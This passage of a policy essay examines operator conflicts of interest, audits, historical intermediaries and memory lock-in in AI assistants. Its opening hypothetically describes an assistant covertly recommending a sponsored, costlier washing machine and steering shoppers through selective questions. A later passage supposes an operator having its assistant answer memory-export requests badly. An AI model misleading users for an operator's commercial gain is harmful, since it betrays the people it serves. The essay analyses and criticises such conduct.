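OpenAI took no cut of purchases when Wallet opened, so suppose Joanne uses another operator's assistant. Two washing machines would suit her equally well, one at $640 and the other at $700. The maker of the $700 machine pays the operator $50 for each sale, and the assistant recommends that machine without mentioning the payment. Joanne buys it, spending $60 more than she needed to, and has no reason to suspect anything.

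The operator could comply with Erickson's rule by disclosing the payment. This would warn Joanne, but it wouldn't tell her whether the payment had affected the recommendation or which machine she should buy instead. Lange draws on a stricter part of fiduciary doctrine, which requires a fiduciary to eliminate a conflict, neutralise it or cease to act. The operator could refuse payments from sellers, keep them from influencing its advice, or stop recommending washing machines. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) suggests that brands compete through their own clearly labelled sales agents, so that the general assistant can remain on the buyer's side.

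Even if the $700 machine is the better one for Joanne and she loses nothing, the operator has still taken money that gave it a reason to mislead her. Lange holds that a developer can breach its obligations without harming the user, much as a lawyer betrays a client by secretly taking money from the other side, even if the client wins. Republicans would agree, since they object to the master's power even when he is kind. The rule is also easier to apply, because a court wouldn't have to work out which washing machine was best for her.

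Users can do a little to protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisited an experiment in which most of 23 leading models, when gently prompted, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. It tested four short requests that a user could add. The most effective one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero across two from OpenAI. But users have to know to ask, and the test covered only steering in the final recommendation.

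An assistant can also favour a product earlier in the conversation, through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this with simulated shoppers. Suppose the paying manufacturer makes the quietest machine but charges a lot for repairs. The assistant asks Joanne how much noise matters, and she truthfully says it matters a great deal, but it never asks about repairs, which matter more to her. The part of the system that ranks the machines may have no information about the payment and rank them strictly by her answers, yet still recommend the wrong one. Asking for a table won't help her if the table leaves out repair costs.

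An auditor who checked only the final ranking would therefore miss the breach. A better audit would use invented shoppers with known preferences, including some for whom the sponsored product was best. It would run the whole conversation with and without the payment in place, and compare the assistant's questions as well as its recommendations. The auditor would need the operator's payment records and standing instructions, and a copy of the system that users actually get.

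The audit would also have to be large. Suppose the assistant recommends the paying company's machine to 40 per cent of shoppers without the payment and 45 per cent with it. If the auditor tests 100 shoppers each way, chance will typically produce a difference of about 7 percentage points, which could hide the effect. With 10,000 each way, the typical chance difference falls to about 0.7 points, and the 5-point effect would be easy to detect. Joanne could never run such a test herself, but a regulator or consumer group could run it for everyone.

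Loyalty is much harder to define and check when she asks about the school levy. No seller pays a commission, and nobody can say which vote is best for her as they might with a washing machine. If the operator owned a data centre that the levy would tax, a duty of loyalty would at least require it to tell her. But if the operator simply preferred one side, the auditor couldn't check for bias by switching off a payment, because there would be none.

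## What earlier everyday intermediaries did with their power

After the American presidential election of 1876, Democrats accused the telegraph company and the news service that used its lines of quietly favouring one side, which the operator of an AI assistant could also do in a public vote. Three other cases show what can happen when one organisation stands between ordinary people and things they need: the company town, a federal data centre that American officials considered in the 1960s but never built, and the health codes that people in China carried on their phones during the Covid-19 pandemic. For each case, we ask what the intermediary handled, why people relied on it, whether anyone used its power against them, and what limited that power.

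### The telegraph and the election of 1876

Western Union started in 1851 and grew by buying or merging with other telegraph companies. By 1866 it controlled more than 90 per cent of the American telegraph business, according to the historian Menahem Blondheim in *Rehearsal for Media Regulation* (2004). It worked closely with the Associated Press (AP), which New York newspapers had founded in 1846 to share the cost of gathering news. Contemporaries called the pair "a double-headed monopoly". Few Americans ever used the telegraph, but nearly all who could read saw AP's reports in their daily paper, usually without having heard of AP. Small-town editors depended on these reports because they couldn't afford their own correspondents elsewhere in the country.

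In the 1876 US presidential election, the Democrat, Samuel Tilden, won 51 per cent of the popular vote to 48 per cent for the Republican, Rutherford Hayes. The result in three southern states stayed in dispute for months, and Hayes eventually won the electoral college by one vote. Critics have since accused Western Union and the Associated Press of slanting the news, leaking a telegram on election night, and passing the Democrats' private messages to Hayes's side.

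The first accusation has the best support. Cameron Blevins writes in notes on Blondheim's *News Over the Wires* (1994) that AP's coverage favoured Hayes. Hayes was close to AP executives, especially William Henry Smith, according to New America (2010). Nobody knows how many votes the coverage changed. Many newspapers of the time were openly loyal to a party, so readers had other political guidance.

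The second comes from *The Master Switch* (2010) by the law professor Tim Wu. In his account, as History News Network retells it, Western Union leaked a telegram to the New York Times showing that the Democrats weren't yet sure they had won. The Times told the Republicans, who decided to fight on. But HarpWeek gives a more innocent version, in which Democratic leaders asked the Times for its count of Tilden's electoral votes and the editor guessed from the request that they were worried. If so, Western Union only had to deliver a message to the newspaper it was addressed to.

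Lasar (2011), an essay against leaving communication networks unregulated, makes the third and most serious accusation. The evidence for it is mixed. *The Love of Monopoly*, Wu's 2011 review of the historian Richard John's book *Network Nation*, credits John and others with evidence that Western Union meddled in politics and systematically invaded political privacy. According to a source note published by Stanford University, the Union Pacific railway also suspected that Western Union's New York offices were watching its telegrams, but this was only a suspicion. American Heritage reports that House Democrats set up a committee in 1878 to discredit Hayes's victory, and that it found nothing substantial to link him to any irregularity. This finding does more to clear Hayes than Western Union.

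One use of private telegrams is much better documented. Western Union kept copies of messages, and Congress subpoenaed those of both parties. According to American Heritage, some later reached the press and showed that Democrats had tried to bribe the boards that certified the disputed votes. The public learned something important, but the senders had trusted the company with messages that their opponents could later use. If an AI assistant's operator stores years of conversations, other people could likewise use them against the users, even if the operator never wants to read them.

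Laws were slow to limit the two companies. Congress passed a Telegraph Act in 1866 to encourage competition, and Wolff, in *The Telegraph Act of 1866*, sees the debate over it as a bold response to a monopoly of unprecedented size. In *The Historical Role of Communications Networks* (John and Jin, 2021), John credits the act with a brief rivalry in the 1870s, when two telegraph magnates fought over the patents of Thomas Edison and Alexander Graham Bell. One result was the telephone. Western Union had declined to buy Bell's patents for $100,000, and the telephone did more than any statute to end the company's dominance.

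Attempts to nationalise the telegraph failed, and Congress didn't make telegraph companies common carriers, which must serve customers without favouritism, until 1910. The Associated Press (AP) faced lasting competition only after rival news services opened in 1907 and 1909, and the Justice Department had to force Western Union to carry their reports, according to Revolutions in Communication's *Three monopolies that built the telegraph*. In 1945 the Supreme Court struck down AP rules that let members block competing newspapers from joining.

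### Company towns and company money

AP's reporting was especially open to company influence in the coalfields. AP took its reports from member newspapers, and Revolutions in Communication notes that coal companies owned those newspapers in West Virginia. In 1914 the socialist magazine *The Masses* accused AP of bias against striking miners. The miners depended on the same companies for nearly everything else. In the early 1920s about four in five West Virginia miners lived in company houses, and many bought their food at a company store with scrip, money that the company issued and only its own store had to accept.

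Companies built these towns partly because a new mine in a remote valley had no houses or shops nearby, and nobody else would build them for a seam that might run out. Scrip was useful too, since miners could draw it before payday against wages they had earned. If they needed cash, they could sell it, usually for less than its face value.

The most famous company town was meant to be a model one. George Pullman, who made railway sleeping cars, began building it south of Chicago in 1880. It had brick houses, indoor plumbing, a library and a theatre, and Pullman's company owned all of it. The economist Richard Ely visited and wrote in 1885 that the town was "benevolent, well-wishing feudalism". He admired the houses but noticed that residents were afraid to criticise the company and had no say in how it ran the town.

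In the depression of 1893 the Pullman company cut wages by about a quarter but didn't lower the rents it charged workers in its company town. Its workers went on strike in May 1894, railway workers across the country refused to handle Pullman cars, and President Grover Cleveland sent in troops. A federal commission later found that Pullman's rents were 20 to 25 per cent higher than those for similar homes nearby. George Pullman didn't pay workers in scrip or formally require most of them to live in his town, but his tenants thought they would be the last to lose their jobs, which gave them a reason to stay. In 1898 the Supreme Court of Illinois ruled that the company's charter didn't allow it to own a town and ordered it to sell the houses.

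British reformers had begun to attack payment in goods or tokens, known as truck, much earlier. The Truck Act of 1831 required employers in certain trades to pay wages in coin. Employers found ways round it, and a government commission was still documenting truck in 1871. Parliament extended the law to nearly all manual workers in 1887 and restricted fines and deductions from wages in 1896.

American states passed similar laws, but some judges thought workers should be free to accept whatever payment they liked. In 1886 Pennsylvania's highest court struck down one such law as an "insulting attempt to put the laborer under a legislative tutelage". The judges thought the state was acting like Tocqueville's guardian, though the miners were more likely to see the company in that role. In 1901 the US Supreme Court upheld a Tennessee law that made employers redeem scrip in cash.

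Historians still disagree about how badly the companies treated their customers. In work published in 1986, the economic historian Price Fishback found that prices at coal company stores were often close to those at independent shops nearby, and that many miners received a good part of their wages in cash. He thinks competition explains this, because a miner who disliked one company's terms could move to another mine. His evidence weakens the popular picture of miners permanently in debt to the store.

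But prices in an ordinary month don't show what a company could do in a dispute. A miner's lease usually ended with his job, so companies could evict strikers and their families, and in West Virginia they did so on a large scale in 1912 and 1920. With a separate landlord, the strikers would still have lost their wages but would have kept their homes longer. This is the best historical parallel for the worry that if one assistant knows about Joanne's health, finds her jobs and handles her money, a quarrel over one of these might affect the others.

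### The data centre that Congress stopped

In 1965 a committee of social scientists led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles recommended that the US government create a national data centre. Federal agencies held information about taxes, pensions, health and employment on millions of punch cards and thousands of computer tapes, and researchers who wanted to study poverty couldn't easily combine these records. People had given the agencies this information because the law required it or because they wanted a benefit. The centre would have stood between the agencies and researchers, and most citizens would never have dealt with it.

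The centre's supporters said it would produce statistics, not files on individuals. But to match a person's tax record with her employment record, the centre would have needed some way to tell that both were hers, and anyone with access to that link could have assembled a file. Witnesses made this point at hearings that Representative Cornelius Gallagher of New Jersey held in July 1966, and newspapers took it up. In 1968 a House committee advised against going ahead until planners could guarantee privacy, and the proposal went no further.

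Nobody built the data centre, so the case can't show how its managers would have behaved. It does show that a legislature can stop such a system before people come to depend on it, which is easier than dismantling one later. It also shows that a fight over one visible database can leave others alone. Private credit bureaus had been keeping track of Americans since the nineteenth century, as the historian Josh Lauer describes in *Creditworthy* (2017). By the late 1960s they held files on more than 100 million people and had started to computerise them. *The Known Citizen* (2018), Sarah Igo's history of American privacy, describes the dispute over the data centre as part of a wider alarm about how much government agencies, schools and businesses already had on file.

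Congress responded with several narrower laws. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave people a right to learn what was in their credit files and dispute mistakes. In 1973 an advisory committee to the health department published principles for any organisation that keeps personal records. One was that people must be able to stop information collected for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. Under that principle, Joanne could keep the question she asked her assistant about her heart out of her job search. The Privacy Act of 1974 put many of the principles into law, but mainly for federal agencies and with many exceptions. Congress never passed a general law that applied them to every private company.

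### Red health codes in Zhengzhou

WeChat, a Chinese app owned by Tencent, had about 1.3 billion monthly users in 2022. People used it to send messages, pay in shops, book doctors and deal with government offices, so it is probably the closest thing to a universal intermediary before AI assistants. From February 2020, local governments also used WeChat and its rival Alipay to issue health codes. People with a green code could enter shops and stations. According to Sixth Tone, officials were supposed to give red codes only to people with COVID-19 and their close contacts.

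On 18 April 2022 customers of several small rural banks, most of them in Henan province, found that they couldn't withdraw their savings, according to Yicai Global's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again*. Many travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest. In June some scanned in at the main railway station and saw their health codes turn red, as they told Bloomberg's Chang and Luo (2022), in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app*. Others were blocked before they set out. The Christian Science Monitor's *Frozen bank accounts and unfinished homes* describes an IT worker at home in Wuhan, in the next province, who checked his phone and found that he could no longer travel.

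Of the four cases, this one has the strongest evidence of abuse, because the authorities admitted it. On 22 June the city's Communist Party discipline commission announced that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, 446 of them in Zhengzhou. It named two senior officials in the city's Covid command who made the decision and three people who carried it out, according to Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*. But the commission belongs to the same party as the officials it punished, and no independent body checked whether anyone higher up had known.

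Even after the punishments, depositors were again finding red codes on their phones in July, Sixth Tone reported, and Yicai Global could not find out why. The codes themselves disappeared that winter without a court ruling or new law, when the government gave up its zero-Covid policy.

City officials turned the codes red, and there is no sign that Tencent chose to. But Tencent had helped make the code something people needed dozens of times a week, and a local government used that dependence for its own purposes. The depositors also relied on WeChat to resist. They compared notes in its chats, discovered that the people with red codes were the people with frozen accounts, and told journalists. They could do this because a code was either green or red, which made the abuse easy to see. A slanted answer from an AI assistant about a school levy would be much harder to spot.

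### Monopolies of knowledge and legible citizens

The Canadian economic historian Harold Innis drew an influential theory from much older cases. In *Empire and Communications* (1950) and *The Bias of Communication* (1951), he argued that each medium suits some kinds of power better than others. Clay and stone last but are hard to move, so they favour priests and long-lived traditions, while papyrus and paper are easy to carry and favour officials who govern large territories. Innis said that a group that masters a society's main medium gains a "monopoly of knowledge". Medieval monasteries had one because they controlled the copying of parchment manuscripts.

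Innis thought that such monopolies eventually provoke their own replacement, because the people they shut out turn to a different medium. Paper and printing broke the monasteries' monopoly this way, and the telephone arguably broke Western Union's. But Innis credits the medium with much of what people did with it. John points out that the French state ran its optical telegraph, a chain of signalling towers, while merchants ran theirs in Britain and the United States. The technology was much the same, and who controlled it depended on politics. If John is right, the fact that assistants run on large, expensive models doesn't determine who will control them.

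In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott calls a society legible when officials can understand it from their desks. Villages used to have local measures, complicated land customs and people with no fixed surname, which made them hard for a tax collector to understand. States therefore imposed standard measures, land registers and permanent surnames. The resulting records left out most of what mattered locally, but they allowed officials to find, tax and conscript people.

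In Scott's central example, German foresters in the late eighteenth century replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species so they could predict how much timber they would get. The first crop grew well, but the second often did badly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, insects and fungi that kept the soil healthy, none of which had appeared in their accounts. Scott thinks the same thing happens to people when a government has a simplified plan, great confidence in it, the power to impose it, and a society too weak to resist. He doesn't think legibility is always bad, since a state also needs it to vaccinate children or pay pensions.

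A health code is an extreme case of legibility, because it reduces a person to a colour. An assistant, by contrast, can take in Joanne's commute, budget and worries in her own words, without forcing them into fixed categories. This should prevent some of the blunders that Scott describes. But officials' ignorance also protected people, because a state can't easily direct those it knows little about. An operator with access to people's conversations with the assistant could know a whole population in the detail that only neighbours used to have.

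### Wu's cycle of open and closed systems

Wu finds a more specific pattern, which he calls the Cycle, in the history of the telephone, radio, film and the internet. A new technology starts out open, and amateurs and small companies experiment with it. Customers then grow tired of poor quality, and established businesses feel threatened. A powerful company, often with the government's help, takes control and makes the technology work smoothly, and its customers enjoy a golden age. The system stays closed until a new invention restarts the process.

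*Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?*, a 2011 review of *The Master Switch* by Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo, argues that this is only one of many possible cycles. After Bell's first patents expired in 1894, thousands of independent telephone companies appeared, and by 1907 they had slightly more telephones than Bell. Wu presents them as a more open alternative. Some were farmers' cooperatives, but the better-established ones were ordinary businesses that hoped to become monopolies themselves and opposed rules that would have made them connect with competitors. Western Union doesn't fit the pattern either, because the company that displaced it was just as closed.

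John is harsher than this, and thinks Wu gives too much attention to maverick inventors, repeats the Bell company's publicity and overlooks city governments, whose rules on prices and entry shaped the early telephone business. These criticisms make the Cycle a poor predictor of what will happen to AI assistants, though it may still be a useful reminder that open markets can close.

According to Wu's review of *Network Nation*, Americans tried competition in telephones and found it frustrating. In 1918 the government took over the industry, then raised the rates, faced a strike, and gave it back within about a year. After that, most people accepted Bell's monopoly because its phones worked. Wu thinks Google and Facebook became dominant for the same reason, and that the important questions are what the public asks of a popular monopoly and how long the monopoly lasts.

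Assistants may also have skipped the Cycle's open phase. Komaitis (2026), in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, points out that nobody owned the internet's basic protocols, so people could still build alternatives after a few large platforms had taken over. The leading AI systems were centralised and closed from the start. He concludes that the chance of AI helping democracy on balance is "effectively zero". That goes well beyond his evidence, and he himself mentions models that people can inspect and run on their own machines. But those models would offer a similar alternative only if they became good enough and easy enough to use.

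### Harari's networks and their new member

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that information has mainly served to connect people into networks rather than to depict reality, and that a false story can connect them as well as a true one. Printing, for example, spread manuals for hunting witches as well as science. More information therefore doesn't automatically produce more wisdom. Harari thinks networks need, above all, strong ways to find and correct their own mistakes, such as peer review in science, or elections, courts and a free press in democracies.

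He thinks AI differs from every earlier medium because it can make decisions and produce ideas by itself. A printing press couldn't choose which book to print, and a telegraph couldn't write the news. He expects conversational AI to compete for people's intimacy, whereas social media competed for their attention, because a trusted friend can change someone's mind in ways that a newspaper can't. He also suggests that twentieth-century dictatorships were held back because officials at the centre couldn't process all the information they received, and that AI might remove this handicap.

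One of Harari's main examples is Facebook in Myanmar, where the company's algorithms promoted hateful posts about the Rohingya minority in 2016 and 2017. Harari says that the algorithms made the fateful decisions, since no employee told them to spread hatred. This is an odd way to assign responsibility, and it makes it easier to forget that people at Facebook set the algorithms to maximise engagement and could have changed that goal when they saw the results.

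The historian Daniel Immerwahr, who reviewed *Nexus* in The Atlantic, questioned whether so sweeping a warning helps anyone avoid the danger. The political scientist David Stasavage offers a more limited account in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020). Early rulers often had to govern with councils because they didn't know what their subjects produced and couldn't tax them without their cooperation. Better maps, writing and measurement reduced that need. But Stasavage finds that democracy was more likely to survive where people had firmly established the habit of governing together before rulers built a capable bureaucracy. On this view, the same assistant could be much more dangerous in a country where that habit is weaker.

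### Where the comparison with an assistant fails

None of these intermediaries held a conversation with each of its users. A telegraph clerk could read messages but had no time to think about most of them, and customers who wanted privacy could write in code, as politicians of both parties did in 1876. Joanne can't write to her assistant in code, because it has to understand her to help. She also tells it her hopes and fears, much as Foucault's penitent told the confessor, while Western Union knew only what a customer had paid to send.

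Most of these powers were eventually limited, but too slowly for the history to be reassuring. Congress took 44 years to get from the Telegraph Act to common carriage, and Pullman's tenants waited 18 years for a court to break up his town. ChatGPT reached 1.2 billion weekly users in four years. The exception is the data centre, which had no satisfied customers to defend it and which Congress stopped within about three years.

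In other ways the comparison makes assistants look worse than they are. An assistant's operator can't evict Joanne or stop her from boarding a train, unless a government or landlord starts to rely on the operator's records. She can also put the same question to two assistants in a minute and compare the answers, while a miner couldn't rent from two companies at once to see which treated him better.

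The choice of cases also matters, because historians write about Pullman and Zhengzhou for what went wrong there. The American post office was an everyday intermediary for far longer, and for most of that time people worried about it much less. John thinks it helped create a national identity in the country's first decades. In 1878, while politicians were still fighting over old telegrams, the Supreme Court held that officials needed a warrant to open a sealed letter. But the post office had failures too. In 1835 the postmaster in Charleston refused to deliver antislavery pamphlets, and the postmaster general let him.

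*Debating New Media* (2023) proposes that historians study Victorian networks through the concerns of their own time rather than as ancestors of the internet. That is a good reason not to expect an assistant's operator to behave like Western Union. The cases are more useful for showing which protections depended on circumstances that may not recur. The miners Fishback studied could get fair prices partly because they could take their skills to the next valley with little loss. If Joanne's assistant works well because it has years of information about her, she may lose much more by switching.

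## Whether users can leave an assistant that holds their memory and identity

Joanne can open an account with a competing assistant in a few minutes, and most of the well-known ones have a free version. But a new assistant won't have a record of which employers have turned her down, what she can afford or what she has said about her heart. She may also have grown fond of the old one, or be out of practice at things it did for her. Lock-in exists when obstacles like these keep people on terms they would otherwise refuse.

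### How an assistant remembers

A language model's memory of Joanne is information stored outside the model, which other software searches and copies from. The model itself doesn't learn from its conversations with her. Training fixed its parameters, which are the same for every user.

Suppose a user tells her assistant in September that she would take a pay cut to avoid night shifts. A program, often a language model itself, selects this as worth keeping and saves it as a note or adds it to a running profile of her. When she asks for new vacancies in November, the system searches what it has saved about her and retrieves this preference. It gives the preference to the model along with her question and the operator's standing instructions. The model reads all of this as one text and leaves night-shift jobs out of its answer.

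*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) compares four ways of storing such a history: keeping the whole transcript, splitting it into chunks that can be searched, having a model write notes, and filling in a fixed form with entries such as "Project A, deadline, Friday". A full transcript loses nothing but is slow and expensive to reread. Notes are short, but what they leave out depends on the model that writes them.

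As ChatGPT's memory improves, users have more to lose by leaving. The memory has moved from short notes towards a profile of the user. When it launched in April 2024, it mostly saved what users told it to remember. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, added a year later, that reads past chats and works out what matters. A new version, which Thurrott dates to 4 June 2026, also revises old entries. After a trip, for example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". In OpenAI's internal tests, factual recall rose from 67.9 per cent in 2025 to 82.8 per cent in 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*.

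Users can see only part of this. ChatGPT shows them a summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit details and that the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. Deleting something is also laborious. If Joanne wanted ChatGPT to forget the flutter in her chest, she would have to delete the chat, any separate memory saved from it, and any file or connected app that mentioned it. These limits matter because people tell assistants a lot. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found psychological information in 52 per cent of the ChatGPT memories it examined.

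### The account, the profile and the self

When people say an assistant holds someone's identity, they may mean her account, the profile the system acts on, or her own understanding of who she is. If she left the assistant, she would lose something different in each case.

Joanne's account proves who she is. OpenAI may ask her to verify that she owns it before giving her a copy of her data. If she uses a dot, the account also holds the passwords, connections and rules that the dot works with. She can't take the account to a competitor, but she can replace it in an afternoon by reconnecting everything. A small operator may have more trouble than OpenAI vouching for her, because shops whose firewalls recognise OpenAI's agents may still block the small operator's agents.

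An assistant treats its profile of a user as true when it ranks job vacancies or writes letters for her. She can move some of that profile to another assistant, but she may not want to, because it can contain mistakes. *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times in May 2026, gives the example of a parent who asks a chatbot about a child's ADHD symptoms. Weeks later, the chatbot may tailor its productivity advice to attention problems that the parent doesn't have.

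Joanne would keep her understanding of herself if she left the assistant, but the assistant may have helped to form it. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou) starts from the idea that people become who they are through their dealings with parents, friends, colleagues and tools. An assistant that answers Joanne's emails and plans her days takes part in those dealings. A human secretary would too, but would also have a life and a point of view separate from hers.

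The philosopher Lucy Osler told the Journal that chatbots build a story about a user and repeat it as fact. "They can box you in," she said. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, told a chatbot that he and his wife had separated. It then blamed the divorce when he had a bad day at work or asked for help with his schedule. He now uses different chatbots for different parts of his life. An assistant that remembers nothing can appeal to someone in his position.

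*The Memory Wars* (Brcic, 2025) suggests that leaving an assistant that remembers your goals could feel like an amputation. It draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argue that a notebook can be part of someone's mind if it plays an active enough role in their thinking. Brcic calls memory the most potent form of lock-in created so far, but his evidence is mainly his own preference for the assistant that knows him best.

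### Emerson's rule and the price of staying

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence grows with how much B wants something A controls, and shrinks with how easily B can get it elsewhere. Emerson defined power as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. An operator could therefore have a lot of power over a user who relies on its assistant for everything and very little over one who uses it only for recipes.

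Emerson's rule also implies ways for the weaker party to reduce the imbalance. Joanne could decide she wants less from the assistant, or find another source for what it provides. She could join with other users, as in the associations Tocqueville recommended. She could also make the operator depend more on her by giving it something it values, such as praise or status, though this is unlikely to work for one subscriber among a billion users.

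Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, describe how an assistant's memory can give its operator power over the user. Two people who know each other both forget most of what they have said, which makes it easier to forgive and to change. An operator can keep, search and combine the whole history of a relationship, while the user remembers only a little of it. Dorri and Zwick call this imbalance "memory power asymmetry" and say that it exists even if the operator never abuses it, much as republican theorists say that a kind master still has power over a slave. They imagine a customer who disputes a change to her subscription and has no record of her own to check against the archived conversations the company quotes.

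The paper argues that people come to depend on the assistant over time to tell them what they decided last year, while the assistant does not depend on their memories. It expects this to make leaving harder and markets more concentrated, and it expects strong rights to move data to weaken both effects. The paper offers these as propositions for others to test and has no data of its own. The dependence is also less one-sided than in the paper's example, because Joanne can download her ChatGPT chats with a viewer that searches them.

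The cost of switching sets a limit on how much an operator can worsen its terms without losing a user. Suppose leaving would cost Joanne *s* dollars, including the value of her time, and a competitor's assistant is otherwise just as good. She considers the next *T* months when deciding whether to leave. If her operator makes its terms worse by *w* dollars a month, staying costs her *wT* over that period. She will stay as long as *wT* is no more than *s*, so the operator can worsen its terms by up to *s/T* dollars a month.

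If *s* is $240, which might be twelve hours of setting up and explaining at $20 an hour, and *T* is 24 months, the limit is $10 a month. If she could move her history easily and *s* fell to $24, the limit would be $1 a month. She would benefit from the lower limit even if she never left, because the operator would know that she could leave easily.

The cost could come through overpriced purchases instead of a higher subscription. In the earlier example of a secret commission, Joanne paid $60 more than necessary for a washing machine, and two such purchases a year would cost her $10 a month. But the limit protects her only against costs that she notices. It also depends on how far ahead she looks, since someone who thinks only six months ahead would put up with $40 a month. And *s*, the cost of leaving, may grow. If it rose by $10 with every month of use, it would be $480 after four years,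 and the limit would be $20 a month.

An operator may not worsen its terms as far as the limit allows, because it also wants new customers, who lose nothing by choosing another service. If everyone gets the same terms, existing users benefit too. Most businesses can't easily tell which customers would find it hard to leave. An assistant's operator might be able to, because it could estimate from Joanne's history how much she relies on the service. It could then offer her worse terms than it offers a newcomer.

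### Taking the data along

The most obvious part of *s* is the loss of stored history. ChatGPT users can request an export, which may take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link expires after 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the file contains the user's conversations, in a format that other software can read, and "other relevant account data". The page doesn't mention the profile the system has built from those conversations. People with Business or Enterprise accounts can't export their own data and have to ask the workspace's owner.

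An export also doesn't recreate the old assistant, even within ChatGPT. OpenAI tells users who want to move chats between two personal accounts to upload the exported file to the new account. According to OpenAI's guidance for university accounts, an uploaded file is available as a reference only in the conversation where it was uploaded. The old chats don't become part of the new account's history.

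Competitors have tried to make switching easier. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an import tool for its assistant, Claude, according to AlternativeTo's *Claude's memory feature lets you import your preferences & context*. The user copies a prepared request into the old assistant, asking it to list everything it has stored about them, and pastes the answer into Claude. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* promises that this takes less than a minute. But the company's help page, *Import and export your memory from Claude*, calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. The details of Joanne's job search would probably transfer better than her question about her heart.

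This method relies on the assistant she is leaving to write the list. It may leave out or summarise details, and she can't easily check. An operator could also instruct its assistant to answer such requests badly, though there is no evidence that any operator has done this. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes a safer method than pasting a list. Users can also upload their full chat history from ChatGPT or Claude and continue old conversations in Gemini.

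Goyal and Ray's experiments show why the full history matters. They wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions about each, using made-up codes as answers so that no model could know them from training. Two small open models each built memories from these histories, then answered questions using the other's memories. When the memory was a set of notes, accuracy rose by 9.91 percentage points when transferred in one direction and fell by 13.28 in the other. When it was a fixed form, accuracy barely changed.

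So a new assistant can do better with inherited notes than with its own if the old model wrote better ones. In an early check, one model's notes kept 85.6 per cent of the evidence needed for the answers, while the other's kept 64.5 per cent. Goyal and Ray had predicted that switching models would clearly reduce average performance with notes, but their results didn't support this. Once a fact was missing from the notes, though, it couldn't be recovered from them alone. Repairs that used only the notes never reached 90 per cent of the new model's normal performance, while repairs from the original history did so in 34 of 48 cases in one direction of the switch. Both models were far smaller than the ones behind popular assistants, and real conversations are messier than these histories. Still, Joanne would be wise to take her chats as well as the list of memories.

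The computing cost of moving to another provider is a smaller obstacle than it may appear. Developers who build on these models pay by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and get a discount on text the provider has recently processed. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared what two providers charged for identical histories, which only the old provider had recently processed. The new provider charged about 13 times as much for a history of 10,000 tokens and 26 times as much for one of 200,000. The whole difference came from the old provider's discount, not from a charge for moving. Without that discount, the new provider was 44 to 47 per cent cheaper.

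### What European law requires

Since 2018, Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given Europeans a legal right to move their data. The right applies when a company processes personal data automatically, on the basis of consent or a contract, and when a transfer wouldn't harm other people's rights. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) applies these conditions to a fictional customer, Sofia, whose provider offers her data only as PDFs and refuses to transfer it directly. Regardless of what the provider offers, she has a right to the data she provided and the data the company observed from her use of the service.

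If Joanne lived in Dublin, the right would therefore cover her messages. It probably wouldn't cover the assistant's conclusion that she is anxious about money, because European regulators' 2017 guidelines exclude what a company infers from the data. She could ask to see the inference under a separate right of access, but the company wouldn't have to supply it in a form that another assistant could use. This gap matters more as assistants rely more on profiles and less on lists of saved facts.

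Two newer EU laws go further for some services. The Data Act covers data from connected devices and switching between cloud providers. The Digital Markets Act requires continuous, real-time portability, but only from the large platforms that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. *Data Portability Revisited* (Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues, 2025) argues that all these rules still serve the companies that hold the data more than the people it describes. It proposes that people keep their data in a secure space of their own and let services access it there. Paulius Jurcys, who co-wrote the paper, also co-founded Prifina, a company that promotes this approach. His interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and the argument resembles the case for agent advocates.

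European law does little to make competitors accept the data that users export. In April 2026, Google's tool for importing chats into Gemini wasn't available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. A ChatGPT user in Dublin had a legal right to export her chats but couldn't use the tool to move them to Gemini. A user in Ohio could use it, even though she had no such right.

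### Attachment to a particular assistant

Some people would stay with an assistant even if they could move all their data to another one. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) studied teenagers' attachment to companion chatbots, which act as friends, partners or fictional characters. The study filtered 895,600 Reddit posts from 260 communities by keyword, then used a language model to pick out posts probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. It sorted 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts by topic.

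One user kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. Another had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down. Some copied old conversations into new accounts to keep the same characters, but one thought that a character rebuilt on another service wouldn't feel like the same companion. If that is typical, data portability won't remove this emotional barrier to leaving.

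The study can't show how common such attachment is, because the researchers searched for words about attachment, distress and overuse, and told the language model to favour passages about dependence. They also had to guess the writers' ages. A teenager's relationship with a fictional character may also have little in common with Joanne's use of an assistant to find a job.

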